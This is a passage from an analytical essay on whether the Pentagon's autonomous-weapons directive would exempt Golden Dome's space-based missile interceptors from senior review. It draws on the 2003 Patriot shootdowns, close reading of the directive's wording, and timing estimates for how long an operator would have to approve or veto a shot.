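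The laser protecting the sleeping soldiers is close to the case the drafters had in mind in 2012. It defends people on the same base, attacks machines, and has very little time to respond. Golden Dome would also attack machines and have little time, but its weapons would be hundreds of kilometers above the Earth, far from anyone who could switch them off by hand.

Michael also defended automation to Pirate Wires (2026) by saying that nobody can station people in space to see and shoot a missile in the time available. That is true, but an operator on the ground could still approve a shot over a data link. He was more persuasive about the software's tasks, which include telling a warhead from a decoy and choosing a weapon to suit the missile's path. A person with only a minute could not check much of that independently.

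The podcast was partly about Michael's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". During the negotiations, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about using its technology against a missile attack on the United States. The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered.

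Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* dates the exchange to early December 2025 and says the question was about hypersonic missiles. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a defense official places it in January 2026 and describes a single intercontinental missile. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company might have allowed an exception but wanted him to call whenever he needed one, and that twenty people in the room could confirm this.

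Anthropic called the account of Amodei's reply "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. People familiar with the company's view told Semafor that Anthropic had offered an exception for that purpose.

The two accounts differ less than the dispute suggests. On the podcast, Michael recalled Anthropic granting exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He objected to relying on exceptions because he could not predict every use the military would have for AI over the next twenty years. The sides still disagree about the phone call. But Anthropic, which argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and was willing to lose its Pentagon business over them, accepted the use of AI in missile defense by its own account, and partly by Michael's.

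That is some evidence of how widely people share Michael's intuition, but not of whether it is right. His argument assumes that the defense is shooting at an incoming weapon, but in 2003 two Patriot batteries shot at things that were not incoming weapons.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

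The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

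US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the mistake on the failed identification equipment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the existing rules.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two versions of how this happened. In Central Command's, summarized in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles.

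Hawley describes something closer to an accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor turned on its seeker, it found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

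In both versions, the system reported a missile where there was none, but in only one did someone deliberately order a shot. If Hawley is right, the standby setting was the human control, and the officer took the system out of standby without realizing that this amounted to an order to fire.

The Tornado's loss complicates both sides' arguments about autonomy. The crew approved the shot, so the engagement looks semi-autonomous under today's definitions, yet human approval did not prevent the loss. Michael could reasonably cite it as evidence that a person with a minute to decide adds little. But the crew's mistake was to believe the computer, and its classification would have been just as wrong without them. A limit to materiel targets would not have helped either, because both aircraft were materiel and the Patriot crews were trying to hit missiles.

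### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, examined both losses and an incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Its judgment of Patriot was mixed. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

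The board was much more critical of how Patriot worked with other forces. The main electronic identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share what they saw, so a Patriot battery could be operating nearly alone on the battlefield.

Patriot's largely automatic operation was also designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

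Even an accurate system can shoot down friendly aircraft if it observes them often enough. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to do so. If there were two million observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million, it would make two such mistakes on average. Including the nine real missiles, two of eleven engagements would be against friendly aircraft, which happens to match Hawley's count for the war. The error rate would be 0.0001 percent per observation but 18 percent per engagement.

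An orbiting interceptor would have an easier job in some respects, because few aircraft fly near the heights at which it would attack, and a rocket with its motors burning is bright and hard to mistake for a jet. Hawley is otherwise skeptical of automatic firing but thinks it was reasonable for Safeguard. Patriot had to work in lower, more crowded airspace, and he blames the Army for giving it Safeguard's automatic mode without thinking enough about the difference. His distinction supports part of Michael's claim about space.

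But Hawley's approval of Safeguard also depended on its intended use in a nuclear war, when people would accept a high risk of mistakes. Golden Dome would have to operate through years of peace, when rockets regularly carry satellites into orbit and probably none of them is attacking the United States. The ratio of harmless launches to real attacks could be far higher than Patriot's 4,000 to one. "Because it's in space" is a good answer to worries about bystanders, but destroying a Chinese satellite launcher by mistake might look to Beijing like the start of a war even if it killed nobody.

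### Fixes, and the cost of firing late

Defenders of automatic weapons can fairly reply that militaries learn from their mistakes. In December 2004 the U.S. Army said changes to hardware, software and tactics had improved Patriot. Hawley confirms that the Army added oversight to engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to train crews to question the computer's classifications. He thinks the most important change may be the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong.

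He was not satisfied, though, because as of 2017 training was not much longer than before, and crews changed jobs before they became really proficient. Operational tests of new Patriot software still produced similar errors, especially when events departed from the script. An Army general had described the underlying problem to his researchers as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone supervising a defense against intercontinental missiles might go an entire career without facing an attack.

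Misidentification also still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a threat over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's group had faced missile and drone attacks from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. The incident is evidence that identification remains difficult under pressure, whether a person or a computer decides to fire.

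Holding fire is also risky. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, no more Iraqi missiles came after the order.

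CENTCOM (2026) announced that two American service members had died in Jordan on 17 July while US and partner forces were defending against Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. Their deaths are a reminder that people can die when a defense fails, although they are not evidence that a more automatic defense would have saved them. Hawley himself thinks large missile attacks require a high degree of automation. Operators who insisted on controlling each step could become overwhelmed, and people would die because the defense was too slow.

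This is a strong argument for letting some weapons fire automatically, but a much weaker one for skipping senior review. The review happens long before any attack, so it takes up none of the 90 seconds in Michael's scenario. It could delay a new defense by months, which would matter in a war. But it would also let senior officials ask the questions that came up too late for the Tornado's crew, such as how broadly the computer defines a threat and what happens when identification fails. The drafters of 2012 could draw on decades of experience with Phalanx and Patriot, some of it bad. No country has yet put orbiting missile interceptors into service, so nobody has that kind of experience with them.

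## Whether the exemption reaches an interceptor in orbit

No official or outside expert appears to have said publicly whether the local-defense exemption covers a weapon in orbit, so the answer has to come from the directive's wording. Even Just Security's July 2026 critique of the directive's definitions does not discuss the exemption.

The Department of Defense's exemption covers only supervised weapons that attack equipment, and only in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must also protect either a fixed site ("static defense of installations with personnel") or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. A weapon that fails any of these conditions needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

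The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so the same interceptor could be exempt for one mission and not for another. If the military intends to use it for both, the second mission is still not exempt.

An interceptor that hits a missile over northeast Asia less than three minutes after its launch toward the United States qualifies for the exemption only if an operator could stop the engagement in time. Whether an operator could is a hard question. Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, thinks the command system must make decisions without human input. Such a system could still give an operator a veto. If it did not, the exemption would not apply, however the rest of the exemption's text is interpreted.

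### The phrases that fit

A missile is equipment, so it counts as a "materiel target." The exemption is also limited to use "to intercept attempted [...] attacks." An interceptor built to collide with a missile in space could probably also hit a satellite, but hitting a satellite in its usual orbit would not intercept an attack. If the Space Force also intended the interceptor for use against such satellites, this exemption would not cover that use.

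The directive does not define "time-critical", but any sensible definition would include the boost phase. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright 2026) reports that American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and that experts believe the same of Chinese ones. North Korea's Hwasong-18 appears to burn for slightly less. Pentagon studies have found that designers could shorten the burn to less than one minute.

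It is less clear whether the exemption covers interception in midcourse. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers flies for about 35 minutes, mostly after its motors have stopped, and a single warhead with twenty minutes left to fly is not obviously a time-critical target. The exemption's alternative condition, "saturation", would cover some midcourse attacks. Lamb and Grego (2026) give sizes for several limited attacks in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. A rogue Russian submarine crew could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles. Either attack could saturate a defense, especially with decoys among the warheads. It is harder to classify the accidental launch of one missile, which might carry five to ten warheads, as a saturation attack.

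Saturation takes fewer missiles in the boost phase. If only two interceptors are in range, three missiles are too many.

### "Static" and "installations"

The word "static" more likely describes the place under attack than the weapon. The exemption pairs static defense of installations with defense of platforms, which makes sense if the first clause covers fixed places and the second covers things that move. An interceptor in orbit moves at seven kilometers a second, but that motion probably does not disqualify it.

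"Installations with personnel" is harder to apply because the directive does not define an installation. An air base and the Pentagon both qualify, but in ordinary usage a city does not, though it may contain hundreds of installations. Golden Dome's mission is much broader than defending such sites. The executive order that began the program, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), promises to defend "citizens and critical infrastructure". A power plant could count as an installation with personnel, but many citizens live far from any such installation.

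In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), General Guetlein promises a defense that "protects every American". The defense of Guam, covered in the same hearing, fits the exemption much better. The military is linking radars, launchers and a battle-management system to protect one island with bases on it. If a ship offshore joined that network and fired automatically, under supervision, at missiles approaching the island, it would be a clear example of what the 2023 text added.

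### The case for exempting an interceptor

The best argument for a broad reading is that the exemption sets no maximum distance between the weapon and the installation. It includes "networked defense where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation." If a launcher 50 kilometers away qualifies, nothing in that phrase clearly excludes one 10,000 kilometers away. The phrase is also part of the provision on local defense, so "local" cannot mean that the weapon has to be nearby.

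The exemption does not limit the number of installations either, so a lawyer could describe national missile defense as the local defense of several thousand places. Golden Dome's executive order gives this reading some support, because it calls for a "prioritized set of locations to progressively defend". But that list concerns attacks on cities and industry, and the order also calls for weapons that stop such attacks late in a missile's flight. A list of cities would help the Army decide where to put ground batteries. Interceptors in low orbit cannot stay above one city, so the list would be much less useful for placing them.

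Being purely defensive is probably not enough to exempt an orbiting interceptor. Horowitz does describe the Phalanx gun as exempt because it is "purely defensive", and an interceptor that can only stop incoming missiles is arguably just as defensive. But he was explaining one example in passing, and if that were the whole test, the department could have written "defensive weapons" and left out "local", "static", "installations" and "personnel". Elsewhere in the same article, he says the exempt weapons protect "military bases and ships", have existed for decades, and are exempt because existing reviews are adequate for them, none of which is true of orbiting interceptors.

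### What "local" excludes

The narrow reading assumes that "local" must exclude something. The word could limit where the weapon is, where the interception happens or how large an area the weapon protects. The 2023 text rules out a limit on where the weapon is. If "local" limits where the interception happens, a boost-phase interceptor does not qualify for the exemption. Wright calculates that a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers stops burning at an altitude of about 200 kilometers, still near the start of its path, so the collision would happen more than 9,000 kilometers from the place under attack.

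If "local" limits only the protected area, an interceptor in orbit could qualify for the exemption when it defends a base, but not when it defends the whole United States, unless "local" can cover an area that large.

The neighboring exemption, for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, omits the word "local," which suggests that the word matters. The department evidently knew how to exempt a defensive weapon without requiring local defense, and it chose to keep that requirement for installations. It also kept the word in 2023, when it rewrote the text on either side.

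Pentagon officials do not normally call national missile defense local. At the Senate hearing, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, described Golden Dome as "homeland defense" and put Patriot and Aegis under "regional missile defense". These labels are only modest evidence, because Patriot and Aegis are the kind of weapon the drafters had in mind for the exemption. Officials can evidently call a group of weapons "regional" even when each one does local defense.

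There is also a physical problem, which seems to me stronger than the argument from vocabulary.

A boost-phase interceptor has to strike before anyone can know where the missile is aimed. Wright explains that a missile's speed and direction when its motors stop determine where the warhead goes, and that the missile can change course until then. A missile that reaches seven kilometers per second in three minutes gains about 400 meters per second every ten seconds, on average. At intercontinental range, that gain moves the point where the warhead lands by roughly 2,000 kilometers, about the distance from Washington to Dallas. Ten seconds before its motors stop, the missile could still be heading for either city, and the order to fire has to come well before that. An operator could say that the interceptor was defending the United States, but often could not say which installation.

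A successful interception may also shift the danger elsewhere. Wright notes that hitting the booster would probably leave the warhead intact, so it would fall short and could still explode. It could land on people in a third country who had no part in the decision, whereas the wreckage of a missile destroyed by Phalanx falls near the ship the gun is protecting. This does not settle what "local" means, but it is a good reason not to extend an exemption that the department wrote for weapons whose failures mostly cause harm nearby.

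The narrow reading is clearly better for a constellation that defends the whole country. The main doubt is that "local" may be redundant, as many words in official documents are. The under secretary of defense for policy may also issue guidance on applying the directive, and could tell program offices to use the broad reading. Without such guidance, an official who exempted a nationwide boost-phase defense would have to ignore the word "local".

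### The flow chart leaves the word out

Officials use the yes-or-no questions in the directive's flow chart to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. For this exemption, the question is whether a supervised anti-materiel weapon defends "platforms or installations with onboard personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks". The question omits the words "local", "static" and "networked".

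An official who used only the chart could quickly exempt a nationwide interceptor from senior review, provided an operator could intervene. The interceptor targets materiel, the attack it defends against is time-critical, and the country contains manned installations. The policy's text also requires the defense to be local, which the official would have to explain for a system that covers the whole country.

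The directive's text should prevail over its chart. The directive says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review, while the provisions that impose the review cite the full exemptions by paragraph number. The chart also summarizes other provisions loosely. It mentions installations with "onboard" personnel, which makes little sense for a building, and it drops the requirement that uncrewed vehicles be "operationally deployed". Someone defending the broad reading could fairly answer that the department approved the chart along with the text, and that the chart's drafters must have thought "local" unimportant enough to omit, but any summary has to omit something.

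The mismatch could matter because few people may check whether a weapon is exempt. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to make programs document any decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box that programs must check. The documentation must state that the weapon falls within one of the exempting paragraphs, which should lead a careful official to reread the text. But the directive does not require anyone to publish the documentation, and the working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review does so only on request. A mistake based on the chart could therefore persist from the first design to deployment without the three senior officials reviewing the weapon.

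### Protecting the country's leaders

Golden Dome's first phase is a harder case. On 17 September 2026 Guetlein said the program was giving priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the people who would direct a country's response. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes the aim as deterring both a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation.

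The part about rogue nations does not help the case for an exemption, because a "limited" attack, meaning one with few missiles, can require more than a "local" defense. North Korea could aim twenty missiles at twenty cities, and a system that had to stop all of them would be defending the whole country.

Defending leaders is different because the White House, the Pentagon and the few command centers where they work are fixed places with people inside. If the president left by air, the other half of the exemption, for platforms with people aboard, might apply. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive so quickly that the attack would be time-critical even after the missile's motors had stopped. If "local" limits only the protected area, defending leaders meets the condition.

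An interceptor that attacks missiles in the boost phase cannot defend only selected sites. Suppose the Space Force documented that its constellation existed solely to protect leadership sites in Washington. Nobody could tell early enough whether a missile was heading for Washington or Dallas, so the constellation would have to attack missiles bound for either city. Even if the computer could identify a missile bound for Dallas, no commander would hold fire to stay within an exemption. An accurate description of the intended use would be national defense with Washington as the priority.

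Midcourse interception fits the exemption better. After the motors stop, a warhead follows a predictable path, so the defense can estimate where it will land. The Space Force could program an interceptor to attack automatically only when a warhead was heading for one of the listed sites. But the extra minutes also make it easier for a person to approve the shot, so the attack is less clearly time-critical. The strongest case for the exemption would be defense against a short-range submarine attack on a known site, or midcourse interception of too many warheads for people to handle individually. Both would still be very different from the engagements the drafters had in mind.

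Orbiting interceptors may also have little to do with the first phase. The Arms Control Association reports that this phase will focus on connecting existing weapons and leave newer technology to a second phase. The demonstration Space Systems Command plans for 2028 will not be a working constellation, and by the time one is ready, it may have the wider mission.

### Protecting ships

The exemption also covers "networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", which could include an interceptor that protects an aircraft carrier from ballistic missiles. This defense would be local in the sense of protecting a small area, since a carrier is a single object. The attack would probably also be time-critical, because the missiles would have a shorter flight than intercontinental ones.

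Defending a ship may be the best fit for an orbiting weapon under paragraph 1.2.d.(2), if the interceptor attacks only missiles that threaten the ship. That limit is difficult to meet during the boost phase, when a missile that seems to be heading for a carrier might instead be heading for a base on a nearby island. But a base is also an installation with personnel, so the mistake would matter less than it would for a missile that might be heading anywhere in North America. It remains unclear whether the interception has to happen near the ship.

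### Protecting satellites

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The exemption might apply to weapons that protect American satellites. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that the program has discussed ideas for defensive satellites. Interceptors would also need protection because, as Wright points out, an adversary could destroy some of them with cheap ground-launched weapons and then send its missiles through the gap.

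The directive does not specify whether a satellite is a "vehicle". Engineers often call satellites space vehicles, and a satellite that keeps its own orbit could reasonably be called autonomous. But the glossary includes space in its definition of a remotely operated "platform", and the department did not use "platform" in the exemption. "Vehicles and/or vessels" sounds more like drones, trucks and boats. The wording is close to evenly balanced, but the exemption's purpose slightly favors including satellites, since it lets the military defend uncrewed equipment without special approval.

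If satellites count, the exemption is very broad, because a supervised weapon could protect a satellite anywhere against any materiel target. But a program that described its interceptors as defending their own constellation would still need senior review to use them against intercontinental missiles. Those missiles rise through the same altitudes, but a missile that passes the interceptors on its way to the United States is not attacking them.

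A weapon in orbit does not qualify just because it is described as defensive. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, as saying in September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action". Meink did not describe the weapons. If one of them attacked a satellite that was helping an enemy find American ships, it would be protecting sailors, not an uncrewed vehicle, and it would not be intercepting an attack, at least in the ordinary sense. Neither exemption would clearly apply.

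### Jamming and lasers

Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so it does not cover an interceptor that works by collision. But the order that began Golden Dome also calls for non-kinetic weapons to support the interceptors, and some of those might qualify.

Jamming is the clearest example of force that could qualify for the exemption, because the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's policy named "some forms of electronic attack." The 2023 version dropped the example but kept the rule, so an orbiting jammer is probably still exempt if its effects are non-lethal. "Some" implied that not all jamming would qualify, and jamming that made an aircraft crash would be hard to call non-lethal. Even exempt jamming would do little to an intercontinental missile, which can guide itself without radio signals.

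A laser that burned through a missile's casing would be more useful and harder to classify. Guetlein expects the second phase to include directed energy, a category that covers lasers and high-powered microwaves. Military writers often call such weapons non-kinetic because they do not fire a projectile. But the exemption also requires non-lethal force and refers to the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. A laser built to destroy missiles seems a poor match for that policy, even if nobody is aboard the missile. A satellite that carried both a jammer and an interceptor would still need review for the interceptor, unless another exemption covered it.

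The table gives the most likely answer for each mission. The answers under paragraphs (2) and (3) assume that software selects the targets and that an operator can stop an engagement in time. If an operator selected the targets, the system would be semi-autonomous and exempt for that reason.

| Mission | Route | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost-phase defense of the whole country | 1.2.d.(2), installations | Not exempt | Fairly high |
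| Defense of the country against a limited rogue attack | 1.2.d.(2), installations | Not exempt | Fairly high |
| Boost-phase defense of leadership sites | 1.2.d.(2), installations | Probably not exempt | Moderate |
| Midcourse defense of a few named sites | 1.2.d.(2), installations | Could go either way | Low |
| Defense of a crewed ship against ballistic missiles | 1.2.d.(2), platforms | Possibly exempt | Low |
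| Defense of American satellites | 1.2.d.(3) | Slightly more likely exempt than not | Low |
| Non-lethal jamming from orbit | 1.2.d.(4) | Exempt | Fairly high |
| Destroying missiles with an orbiting laser | 1.2.d.(4) | Probably not exempt | Moderate |

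## Whether an operator could stop an engagement in time

The exemptions for local defense and for uncrewed vehicles and vessels apply only to operator-supervised weapons. The Department of Defense considers a weapon operator-supervised if an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails.

The phrase "unacceptable levels" implies that some damage is tolerable. That suits a ship's gun, because an operator who fails to stop the first mistaken shot can still stop the next. But an interceptor that mistakes a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite for a missile does all its harm in one collision, so its operator has to be able to stop the first shot.

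Even a successful veto might not prevent all the damage. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) points out that the United States could end up firing dozens of interceptors over China in response to a suspected North Korean attack, and that any that missed would come down in China or Russia. Interceptors an operator steered away would also come down somewhere, and the Chinese and Russian governments might already have seen them fire. The directive does not define "unacceptable" damage, so a program office could count only collisions.

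### The time to approve and the time to veto

An operator who must approve a shot has to decide before the interceptor leaves its orbit. An operator with a veto can go on deciding while the interceptor flies, until it is too close to the missile to turn away. In seconds:

Time to approve = burn time − margin − detection and tracking − interceptor flight

Time to veto = time to approve + interceptor flight − cutoff

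An interceptor must hit the missile some time before it finishes burning, because a missile that has nearly finished can already reach part of the United States. An operator could not stop the engagement in the last few seconds before impact, because a command for the interceptor to turn away would arrive too late.

The American Physical Society modeled two North Korean missiles. The Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for 170 seconds, and the Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds. To protect every state, including Alaska, an interceptor would have to hit the Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of launch and the Hwasong-15 within 260 seconds, which is 25 and 29 seconds before burnout, respectively.

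Satellites cannot reliably see a rocket until it rises above dense cloud, at about seven kilometers. A solid-fuel missile reaches that height in about 30 seconds and a slower liquid-fuel one in about 45. Computers then need another 15 or 20 seconds to calculate the missile's path accurately enough to aim an interceptor.

In *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026) allows 45 to 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight. The table uses 75 seconds for both missiles because a longer flight lets each interceptor cover a larger area.

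The table's five-second cutoff is an estimate. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, calculate that the kill vehicle, the interceptor's final homing stage, must be able to accelerate at 15 g in its last few seconds and respond within a tenth of a second. One second of sideways thrust at 15 g moves it about 75 meters, more than the length of an intercontinental missile. The rest of the five seconds allows time for the command to pass through relay satellites and for the interceptor to check that it is genuine.

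| Seconds | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Burn time | 170 | 289 |
| Margin | 25 | 29 |
| Detection and tracking | 45 | 65 |
| Interceptor flight | 75 | 75 |
| **Time to approve** | **25** | **120** |
| Cutoff | 5 | 5 |
| **Time to veto, if the computer fires as late as it can** | **95** | **190** |
| **Time to veto, if the computer fires at once** | **70** | **70** |

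These figures assume one missile that does not dodge, modern sensors, an interceptor in the right place and no delay in reaching an operator. The time runs from when the computer is ready to aim. Leaving Alaska and the northern cities undefended would add 20 seconds for the Hwasong-18 and 25 for the Hwasong-15, except in the bottom row. Lamb calculates that a Hwasong-18 could reach Fairbanks after burning for only 137 seconds, which would cut the time to approve from 25 seconds to 17. The time to veto would also be shorter if the interceptor stopped taking commands once its own sensors had picked out the missile's body, which happens about ten seconds before impact, according to *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense* (2004).

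The difference between the last two rows depends on how the computer is programmed. If it fires an interceptor at once, the operator can veto the engagement only during the interceptor's flight, so a shorter flight leaves less time. An interceptor that needed only 40 seconds to reach the missile would leave the operator 35 seconds. The computer could wait before firing a nearby interceptor to give the operator more time, but the missile would then get closer to the speed it needs.

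Most of these numbers come from overlapping groups of people. Lamb co-chaired the physicists' 2003 study, chaired their 2025 study and is a strong critic of Golden Dome. The 2025 study allows that better sensors and machine learning might gain some time, though nobody has quantified how much. Adversaries could also reduce the time available by using faster-burning missiles. A missile that burned for only a minute would leave roughly 15 seconds after the computer was ready to aim.

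### Why a program would prefer the veto

Giving an operator time to approve an engagement would require many more interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates that defending against a single Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, and at least 3,600 if the system allowed 30 seconds for a decision. (These estimates leave out Alaska and the northern cities.) Based on the study's estimated initial cost of $8 billion to $13 billion for a 400-interceptor constellation, the extra 2,000 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion. For ten Hwasong-18s launched in quick succession, the same 30 seconds would raise the requirement from about 16,000 interceptors to 36,000.

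Liquid-fuel missiles burn more slowly, so allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed against one Hwasong-15 only from 400 to 500. But a defense that could stop only slow-burning missiles would be a poor investment, because North Korea already has faster-burning ones.

An operator's veto after launch requires no extra interceptors, because the operator decides while the weapon is in flight. However, an interceptor that fires and then turns away cannot be used again. The American Physical Society estimates that the constellation's motion would take about 200 seconds to restore the lost coverage, and it lists decoy rockets among the likely countermeasures. An adversary could launch a few decoys to draw interceptors out, and an operator who recognized the decoys 40 seconds later would save none of those interceptors.

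The strategies that Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulate in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* would move the decision to fire even earlier. Interceptors leave as soon as the system identifies a threat, before it has determined the missile's precise path, and correct their course on the way. This could substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed, but it depends on detecting launches early and reliably, a problem the paper leaves for later work. In 2012, the National Academies concluded that firing before the computer was ready to aim was counterproductive.

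Under the early-launch approach, an operator could not make an informed decision to approve a shot because nobody would know where the missile was going. The veto would be the only meaningful form of human control. The approach suits a veto in one respect, since an interceptor that takes continual course corrections can already receive commands.

### What an operator could learn in 40 seconds

Some of the time in the table is needed to assess the launch before an operator can make an informed decision. Lamb allows 30 seconds to work out what kind of rocket has been launched and whether it is on an attack path, and Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) gives "30 seconds or more". Against the Hwasong-18, the deadline for approving a shot passes five seconds before a 30-second assessment is finished. An operator could still approve the shot in time, but only before the rocket had been identified.

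If the computer fires at once, 40 of the 70 seconds remain after the assessment for the operator to veto the engagement. Against a solid-fuel missile, an operator therefore has time to make a properly informed decision to veto but not to approve. This reverses the usual assumption that a person in the loop, who must approve each engagement, has more control than a person on the loop, who can only veto it.

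Against the Hwasong-15, the operator would have 90 seconds to approve a shot after the assessment, but only if the system identifies the missile as a slow one early on. The *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004) warns that at the earliest firing time the defense might not be able to tell a liquid-fuel rocket from a solid-fuel one. A cautious program would treat every rocket as the fast, solid-fuel kind and fire.

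The evidence most likely to change an operator's mind in 40 seconds is technical. A second satellite might see no exhaust plume, or the track might move in a way no rocket could. The rocket's motors might stop early, suggesting a shorter-range missile aimed somewhere else. Barton and colleagues note that waiting 30 seconds would let the defense see the first stage of most solid-fuel intercontinental missiles burn out, which helps identify them.

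Intent is much harder to judge. Barton and colleagues think that in many cases the defense could not tell a satellite launcher from an intercontinental missile, because the two can fly such similar paths. It would have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had cleared beforehand. Advance notice from the launching country would help more than another 40 seconds of watching, but someone could enter that notice in the software days earlier. The veto is therefore weakest against shooting down a satellite launcher, the mistake that could start a war, although an operator might still use it if a notice arrived late or somebody forgot to enter it.

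If the operator does nothing, the interceptor continues toward its target. An operator who is unsure whether the target is a missile or a satellite launcher has to weigh wrecking a launcher by mistake against letting a missile destroy an American city, and I suspect most would not intervene.

Operators might be right to be reluctant to veto a shot. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* reports that so little time remains after an interceptor fires that the defense could fire only once, so vetoing a good shot could be disastrous. People do hold fire by mistake. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the drone attack that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan in January 2024. The drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

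### The link and the abort command

A veto also works only if there is a working link to the interceptor and the interceptor responds to an abort command. The link is established technology. The existing ground-based defense sends new target information to its kill vehicles in flight and receives status reports from them, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A boost-phase interceptor would need similar updates because its target keeps accelerating, and the same link could carry an abort command.

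Steering an interceptor away from its target should be easier than hitting the target. Barton and colleagues found that a space-based interceptor would use most of its energy early and have no reserve for major course corrections late in its flight, but an abort requires only a small miss. The Space Force would still have to ask the companies for an abort function, since an interceptor designed solely to hit its target would not need one.

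A broken communications link is a harder problem. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires the operator to be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and its glossary lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. Taken literally, these provisions require that an operator be able to stop the interceptor even when no command can reach it.

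A designer could meet that requirement by making the interceptor turn away if it stops receiving a signal to continue. But an enemy could then disable the defense by jamming the signal. An interceptor that carried on without the signal would resist jamming, but nobody could supervise it once the link failed.

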